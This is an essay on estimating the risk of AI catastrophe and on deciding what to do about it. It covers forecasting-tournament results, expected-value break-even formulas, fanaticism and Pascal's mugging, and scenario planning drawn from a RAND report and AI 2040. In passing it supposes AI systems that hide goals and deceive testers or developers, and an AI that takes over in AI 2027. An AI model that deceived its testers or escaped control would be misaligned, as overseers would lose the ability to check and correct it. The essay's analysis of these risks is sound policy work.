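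"By 2070" also covers a wide range of futures. AGI in 2028 would leave much less time for safety research than AGI in 2068, and a forecaster who had the later date in mind might give a higher probability if asked about the earlier one. Progress in AI surprised the superforecasters more than the experts, so the superforecasters have some reason to move towards the experts' view of what comes next. But better AI also helps defenders, as Buterin argued.

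A reader who initially trusts the experts and the superforecasters equally would put the risk of extinction at 1.7%, the average of 3% and 0.38%. The experts gave the mathematics result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so that result raises the reader's trust in the experts to 79% and the risk estimate to about 2.5%. This calculation assumes that the group that better predicts mathematics contests also better predicts extinction, and there is little evidence for that. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks and found almost no correlation. But only some of the 38 questions were about AI, so the comparison could have missed a modest link.

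The superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes an average chance of less than 10%, and all four happened. That is a reason to be less confident in dismissing the danger because of their 0.38% estimate, but it is weaker support for any particular new estimate. A clearer test will come in 2030, when the tournament's question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say AGI exists is resolved. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

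### What unreliable numbers can still do

Molly Hickman, who co-wrote the paper on the tournament's results and later worked at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that everyone makes claims about the future, and that vague words hide what those claims mean. When Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a reader can't tell whether that means one in a thousand or one in a billion.

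People misunderstand numerical probabilities too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if the person's estimate were about a thousand times lower. But they could notice this difference because she gave a number.

Hickman also gave an example of two people who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. The sceptic puts it at one in a million and the worried person at 10%. They also disagree about something they could observe fairly soon, which is whether an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise the risk of extinction to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would move only from 10% to 10.2%.

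However, the sceptic's numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, already gives a probability of one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman did not point out this inconsistency, but it supports the case for using numbers, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had just said "very unlikely". Fixing it would make the sceptic's estimates consistent, though not necessarily accurate.

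Hickman cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that such forecasts can be useful. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators were still contradicting one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts were helpful because they changed with the news. But invasions have many precedents, and the forecasters learned the outcome within weeks.

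Unreliability also counts against confident low estimates. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that after rejecting everyone's risk estimates, they said that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk of extinction. It is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They partly anticipated this objection in a footnote, where they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That principle concerns the use of state power and gives no reason to think the risk is low. Someone who cares more about precaution could put the burden on the companies that want to build the systems.

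Another reader pointed out that an estimate may already account for the precautions people are expected to take. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, governments would try to deflect it, so the chance of extinction is lower than the chance that such an asteroid exists. Cancelling the deflection programme because the chance of extinction is low would be a mistake. A government could make the same mistake with a low estimate for AI if the forecaster had assumed that governments would act.

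Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a more general argument against very small estimates, using the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated that the danger was minute, but there was some chance that their calculation was flawed. The full probability of a disaster X is

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed),

where "sound" and "flawed" describe the argument behind the estimate. Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the total is about one in 100,000. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The total can't be lower than P(X | flawed) × P(flawed), however small the original estimate was.

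The chance that an argument is flawed is a good reason to distrust Gary Marcus's one in 26 billion as an estimate of AI takeover in general. It matters less for the superforecasters' 0.38%. If their reasoning has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the AI experts' 3% is right in that case, the total rises only to about 0.64%. The same formula also lowers very high estimates of disaster, since an argument that gives disaster a 99.9% chance may be flawed too.

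Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom making a similar point, and reply that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong. Any correction for that chance is therefore another guess, and it can change the result greatly. The online post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* describes how its author first reduced a high estimate to 3.38% to allow for possible biases. A year later the author decided that this kind of correction was completely wrong, and raised the estimate to 17.42% mainly for that reason.

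### The range of estimates in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes the future they consider the median outcome but does not try to quantify probabilities. It also gives predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like earlier technologies, and argues that governments should prioritize reducing uncertainty. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the two camps agree on. Unless strong AGI arrives first, both expect AI to reach the top of existing tests by about 2028 but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. People can check predictions like these within a few years, which is the kind of forecasting Narayanan and Kapoor recommended in 2024.

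Even the arrival of AGI is hard to date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, says that the field has too few forecasts with known results to judge anyone's calibration. It cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The same survey put the full automation of labour, which sounds similar, at 2116, 69 years later.

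By early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and use a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

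Views on catastrophe published in 2026 range from Shahin Kaveh's view that AI will probably never kill us to Buck Shlegeris's estimate of "maybe 20%" for a wide set of disasters. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for extinction within a decade is at least 26 times the superforecasters' median from 2022, although it covers a much shorter period. A government considering a measure that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5% would need to know which of these two figures is closer to the truth. If the measure is worthwhile at a risk of 0.3%, both figures support it.

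## When does a small probability justify acting now?

A precaution is worth taking if the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost. Suppose a disaster has a probability p and would cause a loss L, and a measure that costs C would remove a fraction r of the risk. The measure lowers the probability of the disaster by pr, so on average it saves prL. That is more than C when

p > C / (rL).

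The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If a $10 billion programme would remove a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion loss, it is

$10 billion / (0.1 × $10 trillion) = 1%.

If the risk is exactly 1%, the programme lowers the chance of disaster to 0.9%. It therefore prevents the disaster in only one of every 1,000 possible futures, but on average that is enough to cover its cost.

This calculation gives a dollar lost in a disaster the same weight as a dollar spent on prevention. But a loss of $10 trillion would leave many people much poorer, and a dollar matters more to people who have less money. Allowing for this would lower the break-even probability. Households buy insurance for the same reason, even though it costs them more on average than it pays back.

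Planners rarely know r, but they can use its average if r does not depend on how dangerous the situation is. A programme that is equally likely to remove a fifth of the risk or none of it has an average r of 0.1, so it still breaks even at 1%. If it instead has a one-in-ten chance of removing a tenth of the risk and otherwise removes none, the average r is 0.01 and the break-even probability rises to 10%.

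Often r does depend on the danger. Suppose the programme tests AI systems for hidden goals, and the systems are equally likely to be easy to test or good at deceiving the testers. If they are easy to test, the risk of disaster is 0.2% and the programme removes a fifth of it. If they are good at deceiving the testers, the risk is 1.8% and the programme removes none of it. The overall risk is 1% and the average r is still 0.1, but the programme lowers the overall risk by only 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2%, or 0.02 percentage points, because it works only when there is little danger. That reduction is worth $2 billion, a fifth of the programme's cost.

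A measure can also cause a disaster of its own. If q is the probability that it leads to a separate loss of the same size L, it is worth taking when

p > C / (rL) + q / r.

In the first example, a q of 0.05% raises the break-even probability from 1% to 1.5%. If the loss were a hundred times larger, the first term would shrink to almost nothing, but the second would stay the same. So for a large enough catastrophe, the chance that a precaution will backfire matters as much as before, even though the precaution's price hardly matters.

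### Waiting for more information

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but governments can usually wait and learn more. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied how uncertainty affects irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land.

Suppose a dam would be worth $60 million, and the untouched valley will turn out to be worth either $100 million or nothing, with equal probability. The valley is worth $50 million on average, so a planner who has to make a final decision today should build the dam. If the planner will learn the valley's value within a year, however, they can wait and build the dam only if the valley turns out to be worth nothing. The average outcome is then $80 million, which is $20 million more than building today. That $20 million is the option value of leaving the valley alone, and waiting is the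 better choice unless a year without the dam costs more.

In its summary of Arrow and Fisher's result for students, Syracuse University's Maxwell School says people should irreversibly convert natural land more slowly when they are uncertain about its future value.

For AI, this reasoning favours whichever choice is easier to reverse. A company that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them next year, but it can't get them back once they are published. That is a reason to delay when nobody knows how dangerous the model is, although delay hurts everyone who would have used it. Regulation is harder to classify. A legislature can repeal a licensing law, but it can't revive the small companies that closed because of it, and the large ones that survived may lobby to keep the law.

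Waiting is also less attractive if the measure will work less well later. Take the $10 billion programme again, with a risk of 2%. Acting now prevents $20 billion in losses on average, a net gain of $10 billion. Suppose a year of research would show whether the danger is real. There is a 20% chance that it is, in which case the risk is 10%, and otherwise there is no risk. If the government waits and acts only if the danger is real, there is a 20% chance that it will spend $10 billion to prevent an average of $100 billion in losses. Waiting is therefore worth 0.2 × $90 billion, or $18 billion, which is better than acting now. But if the delay makes the programme half as effective, waiting is worth only 0.2 × $40 billion, or $8 billion, and the government should act now.

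A single policy to help people who lose their jobs to AI can include both kinds of measure. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can wait for job losses or falling wages before they respond. But retraining programmes and benefits that workers can take from job to job require years of legislative and administrative work to set up. If governments start that work only when the losses appear, the help will come too late for many of the people who need it.

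Waiting also works only if somebody acts when the evidence arrives. AI systems have passed professional examinations and beaten tests whose designers expected them to stay difficult for years, and Sarma and colleagues note that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They recommend that governments decide in advance which events should prompt a review of their plans, such as an AI completing a software project of several weeks on its own. They are wary of making the response automatic, because the right threshold is hard to specify beforehand and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

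### Preparing too early and too late

A common argument for acting early is that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues discuss it as the "asymmetry of costs". If very powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and legislators may write rules in a panic. If it arrives in 2050 instead, a government that began preparing in the 2020s has paid early for technical experts, ways to test AI systems, and staff who monitor progress, all of which would have been useful anyway.

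Sarma and colleagues also set out the case against giving short timelines too much weight. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present problems. Early regulation may be badly designed, and large companies can afford to comply with it more easily than start-ups can. Restrictions on open models could concentrate power in a few companies, and some rules could hinder people who use today's AI for defence. Rules may also discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. Officials may underestimate these harms because they are spread out and slow to appear, whereas a disaster would be visible and people would know whom to blame.

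The two arguments are mostly about different measures. The first is about how a disaster compares with the cost of hiring experts, and the second is about the burden of restrictive laws. Someone can therefore accept the asymmetry as a reason for a testing institute but not for a licensing regime. Sarma and colleagues apply it in this limited way. They think security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be much worse than building the means to test for it too soon. They also warn that the asymmetry, taken far enough, can justify almost any amount of spending, since a possible catastrophe is always larger than the cost of the next precaution.

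### Small probabilities and tiny ones

Insurers and regulators often act on probabilities of around 1%. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. In the United States, homeowners with federally backed mortgages must buy flood insurance if they live in an area with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

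People often treat a 1% chance as if it were zero. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many people thought that an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

Regulators sometimes act on much smaller probabilities, but usually for events with many chances to happen. Aviation rules aim to keep the chance of each kind of failure that would destroy an airliner below about one in a billion per flight hour. Airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, and an aircraft can fail in many ways, so a much looser limit would lead to regular crashes.

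Deciding how to act on a tiny probability is harder when the event has only one chance to happen and the stakes are enormous. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen compares a charity that will certainly save one life with a charity that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives on average, and many people would accept that it is better. But a charity with a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives also saves ten on average, and choosing it over the first means letting someone die, almost certainly for no benefit. Philosophers call it fanaticism to hold that any chance of a good outcome, however tiny, is better than a certain benefit if the outcome is good enough.

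### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows how someone could exploit a person who reasons this way. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal refuses. He thinks there might be a one-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would keep such a promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents instead. Pascal refuses again because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. Raising the offer fails because it also makes the promise less believable.

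The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely Pascal thinks it is that he has them and will keep his word. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the money in his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. On average, the offer is worth 100 happy days. Pascal can find no mistake in the calculation and hands over his wallet.

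Eliezer Yudkowsky invented and named the problem. In his version, described in the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Both versions use only finite values, whereas in Pascal's own wager the reward for belief is infinite, so even a slight chance that God exists is enough reason to believe.

Pascal could escape by lowering his probability as the promise grows. If he thought a promise of 1,000 quadrillion days was a thousand times less likely to be true than a promise of one quadrillion, the two would have the same expected value. But this only works if the probability falls at least as fast as the reward rises, and he would need a reason to think it always does.

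### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A simpler way to escape is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended a version of this in 2019 and called it Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who had proposed the idea in 1714. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay that defends Monton, applies the rule to seat belts. A driver has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying in 500 miles, and so about two in a billion in one mile. A driver who ignores chances that small will leave the belt off for every mile, even though the chance of dying in a crash over a lifetime is about one in 100. The essay proposes adding up the risk from repeated choices before applying the threshold.

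A threshold also makes the decision depend on how people describe the danger. This is one of four objections in Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*. If somebody divides a 1% chance of catastrophe into 10,000 equally likely routes, each has a probability of one in a million, and a planner with a higher threshold would ignore them all. The planner would also treat two ignored risks the same even if one were far more likely or far worse than the other. Adding up the probabilities of similar outcomes before applying the threshold helps with the 10,000 routes, but someone has to decide which outcomes are similar.

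Monton suggested replacing the sudden cut-off with a weight that shrinks gradually to zero, so that almost equal probabilities get almost equal treatment. Cibinel (2023) argues that no exact version of the rule can work, because each one either leads back to fanatical choices or produces circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### The case for taking tiny probabilities seriously

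Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, although he finds some of its consequences counterintuitive. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on mosquito nets that will certainly save one life or on research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy minds to run on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. Most people would buy the nets. Wilkinson answers that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, for example, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million.

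His stronger arguments concern the problems that rejecting fanaticism creates. One is that what people should do would depend on distant events that nobody can influence. A small example illustrates Kosonen's version of this argument. Suppose a person can either save one life for certain or take a 28% chance of saving four. Chance will also determine how many lives continue on a distant planet, and the risky option succeeds only if none do.

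| Lives on the distant planet | Chance | Total with the safe option | Total with the risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 24% | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 24% | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 24% | 4 | 3 |

Both options give a 24% chance of a total of two and a 24% chance of a total of three. The safe option has a 28% chance of a total of one and a 24% chance of four, while the risky option has a 24% chance of one and a 28% chance of four. Anyone who thinks more lives are better should prefer the risky option. With a million rows instead of four, the risky option could be a just over one-in-a-million chance of saving a million lives, and it would still give the better set of chances. Someone who prefers to save one life for certain must either reject the better set of chances or let events on a planet they can't affect change their decision. In Wilkinson's version, the irrelevant events can include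 some in ancient Egypt.

Kosonen warns against treating this as a proof. The argument relies on the principles that better chances of better outcomes are preferable and that uncertainty about places we can't affect is irrelevant. If the second principle also covers gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, it contradicts the first. People may therefore have to give up one of them whatever they think about fanaticism.

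*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that no theory avoids the difficulty. It imagines a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 0.999 probability of ten years, then one with a 0.999² probability of 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

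A theory is reckless if it implies that every swap is an improvement and that the last ticket is better than the first. It is timid if it implies that at least one swap is not worth making, because that means giving up a vast improvement to avoid a very slight increase in risk. The third possibility is that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which is inconsistent with the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity hard to believe, and they are not inclined to accept the third possibility either.

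The same choice arises with harms, which matter more for AI policy. A timid theory avoids recklessness about harms, but it must sometimes rank a risk of an enormous disaster as better than a very slightly larger risk of a far smaller disaster. Such a theory usually sets a limit on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas find that limit especially implausible, since another year of suffering does not seem less bad because many others came before it.

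### Is the argument about AI a Pascal's wager?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager. Some people count everyone who might ever live as part of the loss, so they think preventing extinction should always come first, however unlikely it is. Even if only people alive today count, a 1% chance of losing 8 billion lives is an expected loss of 80 million. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments given such a number would consider drastic steps such as stopping AI development. They think this would be very unwise when no sound method supports the 1% estimate.

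The usual reply is that the stated probabilities are not tiny. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by AI is more than ten trillion times higher than Pascal's probability for the mugger. The $10 billion programme breaks even at a 1% probability of a $10 trillion loss, so a person could support it without appealing to infinite values or future generations, and without accepting any of the mugger's offers.

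Even when the danger is substantial, a single measure may barely reduce it. If there is a 1% risk of catastrophe and one person's donation removes a hundred-millionth of that risk, the donation has a one-in-10-billion chance of making the difference. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* bases a new version of the dialogue on such chances, using ordinary actions that have a minute effect on humanity's long-term future. The EA Forum page compares work on such risks to voting, which people do not usually regard as fanatical even though a single vote almost never decides an election. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* similarly argues that people should judge a donation as part of the larger effort it supports. It cites an estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by about one in 100,000, a chance it considers too high to ignore. The problem is smaller for a government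 than for a donor, because a government decides on the whole programme at once.

This reply answers the comparison with Pascal but does not show that the estimates are right. At Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative figure of 0.01%, the same programme would cost $10 billion and prevent only $100 million in losses. Their complaint fits an earlier moment in Bostrom's dialogue, when the mugger presses Pascal for an exact probability and Pascal makes one up. A 1% probability is within the range that people normally act on, so a made-up 1% is harder to dismiss than a made-up one in 10 quadrillion, but it is no better supported.

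### Danger on both sides

The precautionary principle is a more common basis for acting on uncertain dangers. Few people object to a weak version, which lets governments take cost-effective steps against serious harm without waiting for scientific certainty. Strong versions would forbid an activity until someone shows it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that they forbid every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk of serious harm. A ban on nuclear power, for example, prevents nuclear accidents but may lead people to burn more coal. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. He still defended narrower principles for catastrophic and irreversible harms.

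Continuing AI development could lead to a system that nobody can control, but a halt could also contribute to a catastrophe. Countries that obeyed it might fall behind one that cheated, and defenders might lack the tools to stop a pandemic or a cyberattack. Since either choice could end badly, the worst case alone can't determine which is better.

In the formula, this danger is the term q/r. If a halt would remove half the risk from AI but had a 2% chance of causing an equally bad disaster, it could not be worthwhile if that risk were below 4%, even if the loss were infinite. This resembles an old objection to Pascal's wager, that a different god might punish people for believing in the first one. Someone who thinks a halt has only a 0.1% chance of backfiring would put that minimum at 0.2%. So for losses on the scale of extinction, people who disagree about a halt may be disagreeing more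 about its side effects than about the risk from AI.

### What the same probability would justify

The table compares three measures using invented figures. A $100 million programme of monitoring and contingency plans removes 2% of the risk, and the $10 billion testing programme removes 10%. A halt of several years costs $2 trillion in lost benefits, removes 50% of the risk, and has a 2% chance of causing an equally large disaster. The larger loss roughly represents a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity.

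| Measure | Break-even for a $10 trillion loss | Break-even for a $1,000 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and contingency plans | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| Testing programme | 1% | 0.01% |
| Halt to development | 44% | 4.4% |

With either loss, a 3% risk justifies the first two measures but not the halt. The monitoring programme is also worthwhile at the superforecasters' 0.38%, so a government can adopt it without deciding whose estimate to believe. The result for the halt could change under different assumptions. If the halt had no chance of backfiring, for example, it would break even at a risk of 0.4% with the larger loss, and a 3% risk would easily justify it.

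Military planners already prepare for events without predicting that they will happen. Sarma and colleagues point out that a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 requires a comprehensive plan even if officials think it unlikely. Such a plan commits officials to very little if the event never happens, whereas most of the disadvantages of halting AI development come immediately, whether or not the danger is real.

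The formula also adds up costs regardless of who bears them. A halt would take products and jobs from people who think the danger is imaginary, so Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a public justification applies especially to it. They are less demanding about measures with lower stakes, such as preparing for economic disruption. On their view, a probability estimate that is good enough to justify starting a monitoring programme may not be good enough to justify closing an industry, even if the formula favours both.

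A government can prepare for a halt that it does not yet want. Suppose there is a 4% chance that new evidence will raise the 3% risk to 60%, and a 96% chance that the risk will turn out to be about 0.6%. With the smaller loss in the table, a halt at 60% would prevent $3 trillion in losses. Subtracting $2 trillion in lost benefits and $200 billion for the chance of a disaster leaves $800 billion. The ability to halt is therefore worth 4% of that today, or $32 billion. This would justify spending several billion dollars now on ways to verify a treaty, like the crash programme that the AI Futures Project added to *AI 2040*. The money would be wasted if the evidence came too late for a halt to work, or if governments saw it and carried on.

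## Can planners use scenarios without assigning probabilities?

Planners can work out how each policy would do if AI progress were fast and if it were slow, even if they can't agree how likely fast progress is. This is the usual advice for deep uncertainty, when the parties to a decision do not know the probabilities or cannot agree on them. Planners look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many futures, rather than the best policy for the most likely future.

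### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a well-known method of this kind, now called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It begins with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. Analysts list what they are uncertain about and build a computer model that estimates the policy's results under any combination of those uncertainties. They run the model for hundreds or thousands of combinations, look for the conditions in which the policy does badly, revise the policy and test it again. Decision-makers then need only judge whether the conditions that expose the remaining weaknesses are likely enough to worry about.

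Lempert and colleagues used scenarios without probabilities to study economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. Fixed targets for cutting pollution did badly in many futures because they were too weak in some and too expensive in others. A strict early target that governments could relax if it became too costly did well in many more futures.

Planners can compare policies without probabilities by calculating regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out in a given future than the best choice for that future. In the invented example below, preparing means hiring experts, testing AI systems and writing contingency plans, and restricting means limiting AI development now.

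| Policy | Loss if AI is slow | Loss if AI is fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Prepare | 5 | 40 | 5 | 30 |
| Restrict | 40 | 10 | 40 | 0 |

The largest regret from preparing is 30, compared with 40 for restricting and 90 for doing nothing. A planner who wants to minimize the largest regret should therefore prepare, even though preparing is not the best choice in either future.

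Preparing also has the lowest expected loss over a wide range of probabilities. If the probability of fast AI is p, the expected losses are 100p for doing nothing, 5 + 35p for preparing and 40 − 30p for restricting. Preparing is therefore best when p is between 5/65 and 35/65, or about 8% and 54%. Planners still need a probability, but it can be very rough, since two officials who put the chance of fast AI at 10% and 50% can agree to prepare.

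An analyst using robust decision making would next try to improve the policy in the fast future, where it does worst. Suppose the government adds a monitoring system that costs 2 and restricts AI only if the system gives a warning. If the warning comes in time, the total loss in the fast future falls from 40 to 20. If there is no warning, the loss rises to 42.

| Policy | Slow AI | Fast AI with a warning | Fast AI without a warning |
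|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Prepare and monitor | 7 | 20 | 42 |

The largest regret rises from 30 to 32 because monitoring is wasted when no warning comes. A planner who looked only at that figure would reject a change that halves the loss in one of the three futures. Monitoring is worthwhile on average if the chance of fast AI with a warning is above 2/22, or about 9%. Planners should therefore look at how a policy does in every future, not just at its worst result.

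### RAND's advice on forecasts and triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than treat them as dates to plan around. They used language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) to draft most of their RAND report. This is slightly awkward because they also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

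Defence officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They pick scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle. Sarma and colleagues want governments to do the same for AI, paying particular attention to scenarios that nobody has prepared for. They argue that plans for difficult futures often produce tools that also work in easier ones, and that planners tend to settle on futures that are comfortable and seem probable.

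The analogy has limits. Planners know roughly what a war over Taiwan would involve, because they can count ships and study earlier wars. They know much less about what they would need to contain an AI that was deceiving its developers, so they could easily write a detailed plan for the wrong emergency.

Sarma and colleagues partly allow for this by separating measures that are useful no matter when AGI arrives from those that make sense only on a particular timeline. Technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination are in the first group. Strict safety requirements in the near future are justified only if AGI arrives soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs only if it arrives later. Governments that adopt either should say which timeline they are assuming and decide what evidence would make them reconsider.

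One trigger that Sarma and colleagues suggest is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. They also match the evidence to the policy. Security measures should depend on what a model can do in tests, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

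Outsiders would struggle to tell when AI companies had crossed the 50% line, because the best data on how much research AI does is private. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to track this data in a standard form that they could later share. They also concede that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready if AGI comes within a few years, which is the future without a warning in the example above.

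Buterin has suggested a political use for triggers. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes his proposal that people who disagree about AI should agree in advance on some alarming events, such as unemployment above 25% or an extremely severe pandemic. If enough of these happened within a set time, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown. Both sides could accept this deal without agreeing on probabilities, because people who think the danger is exaggerated expect the events not to happen, while people who are worried expect that they will.

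*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that nobody could guarantee that governments and companies would keep such a promise, since they have already passed many supposed red lines with little reaction. Buterin's examples also come late. By the time a quarter of workers had lost their jobs, a slowdown might be much harder to arrange than when AI had only shown in tests that it could replace them.

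### Scenario scrutiny

A scenario can also test a single proposal. In what the AI Futures Project calls "scenario scrutiny," a policy's supporters try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, they ask what happens next and whether anyone in the story is ignoring an obvious way to serve their own interests. If they can't write such a story, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

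If planners propose retraining office workers who lose their jobs to AI, their scenario has to show how long the new jobs would last. If AI can do all office work, the retrained workers might move into manual jobs, but AI researchers would then be working on robots that could do those jobs too. Similarly, if planners propose beating China to AGI, their scenario has to show what the United States would do with a lead of, say, one year. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, sell China a licence or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up, and each choice leads to a different scenario.

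The AI Futures Project also tested laws that make AI companies liable for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain must either keep using an AI that it may not control or fall behind its Chinese rival. The threat of a lawsuit does little to change that choice, because if the AI takes over, there will be no court to hear the case. The team accepts that liability could work well if the main danger is criminals misusing AI. The exercise therefore shows that supporters of liability are assuming misuse is the main danger, and they can defend that assumption.

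The team's best example is the crash programme for verification technology in *AI 2040*, which it added after noticing that its proposed treaty depended on technology that did not exist. It also gave verification a higher priority in its current policy advice. The team did not need a probability to find this gap, because the plan required something that its timetable did not provide.

The AI Futures Project admits that scenarios have several drawbacks. It would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI", so readers can't tell which events the writers are confident about, and may argue over details that don't matter. A story also takes longer to read than a list of principles, and writing one can create false confidence. The team thinks the biggest danger is becoming too attached to one scenario, since even a best guess about the future may be unlikely.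 It therefore recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible futures.

Planners still have to consider probability when a policy is meant to solve only part of a problem. The AI Futures Project suggests finding a story in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how likely that story is and how much the writer had to contrive events to reach it. A determined writer can invent a good outcome for almost any policy, so planners using this method need some sense of which events are too unlikely to include.

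### *AI 2040* as a test of its own plan

The AI Futures Project applied scenario scrutiny to its own proposals in *AI 2040*, which recommends a course called Plan A. In the story, the American and Chinese governments make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The project says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments.

Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that, under the deal, the two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The team estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. This is one reason the plan does not delay superintelligence for fifty years.

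Companies would publish their research, and the countries would arrange for the data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo explained the second measure in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up. The world will have far more computing power after several years of a slowdown, so a race that began then would be faster than the one the deal prevented. Many treaty proposals don't cover what happens if the treaty fails, but writing the story year by year forced the team to consider it.

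The AI Futures Project says that the adoption of the plan in *AI 2040* is a recommendation, but that the effects depicted afterwards are predictions. Alexander says America is wise in the scenario because the writers decided it would be, while other countries have to behave believably. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan before publication, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which parts the team included for realism. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, replied by pointing to a supplement that separates them.

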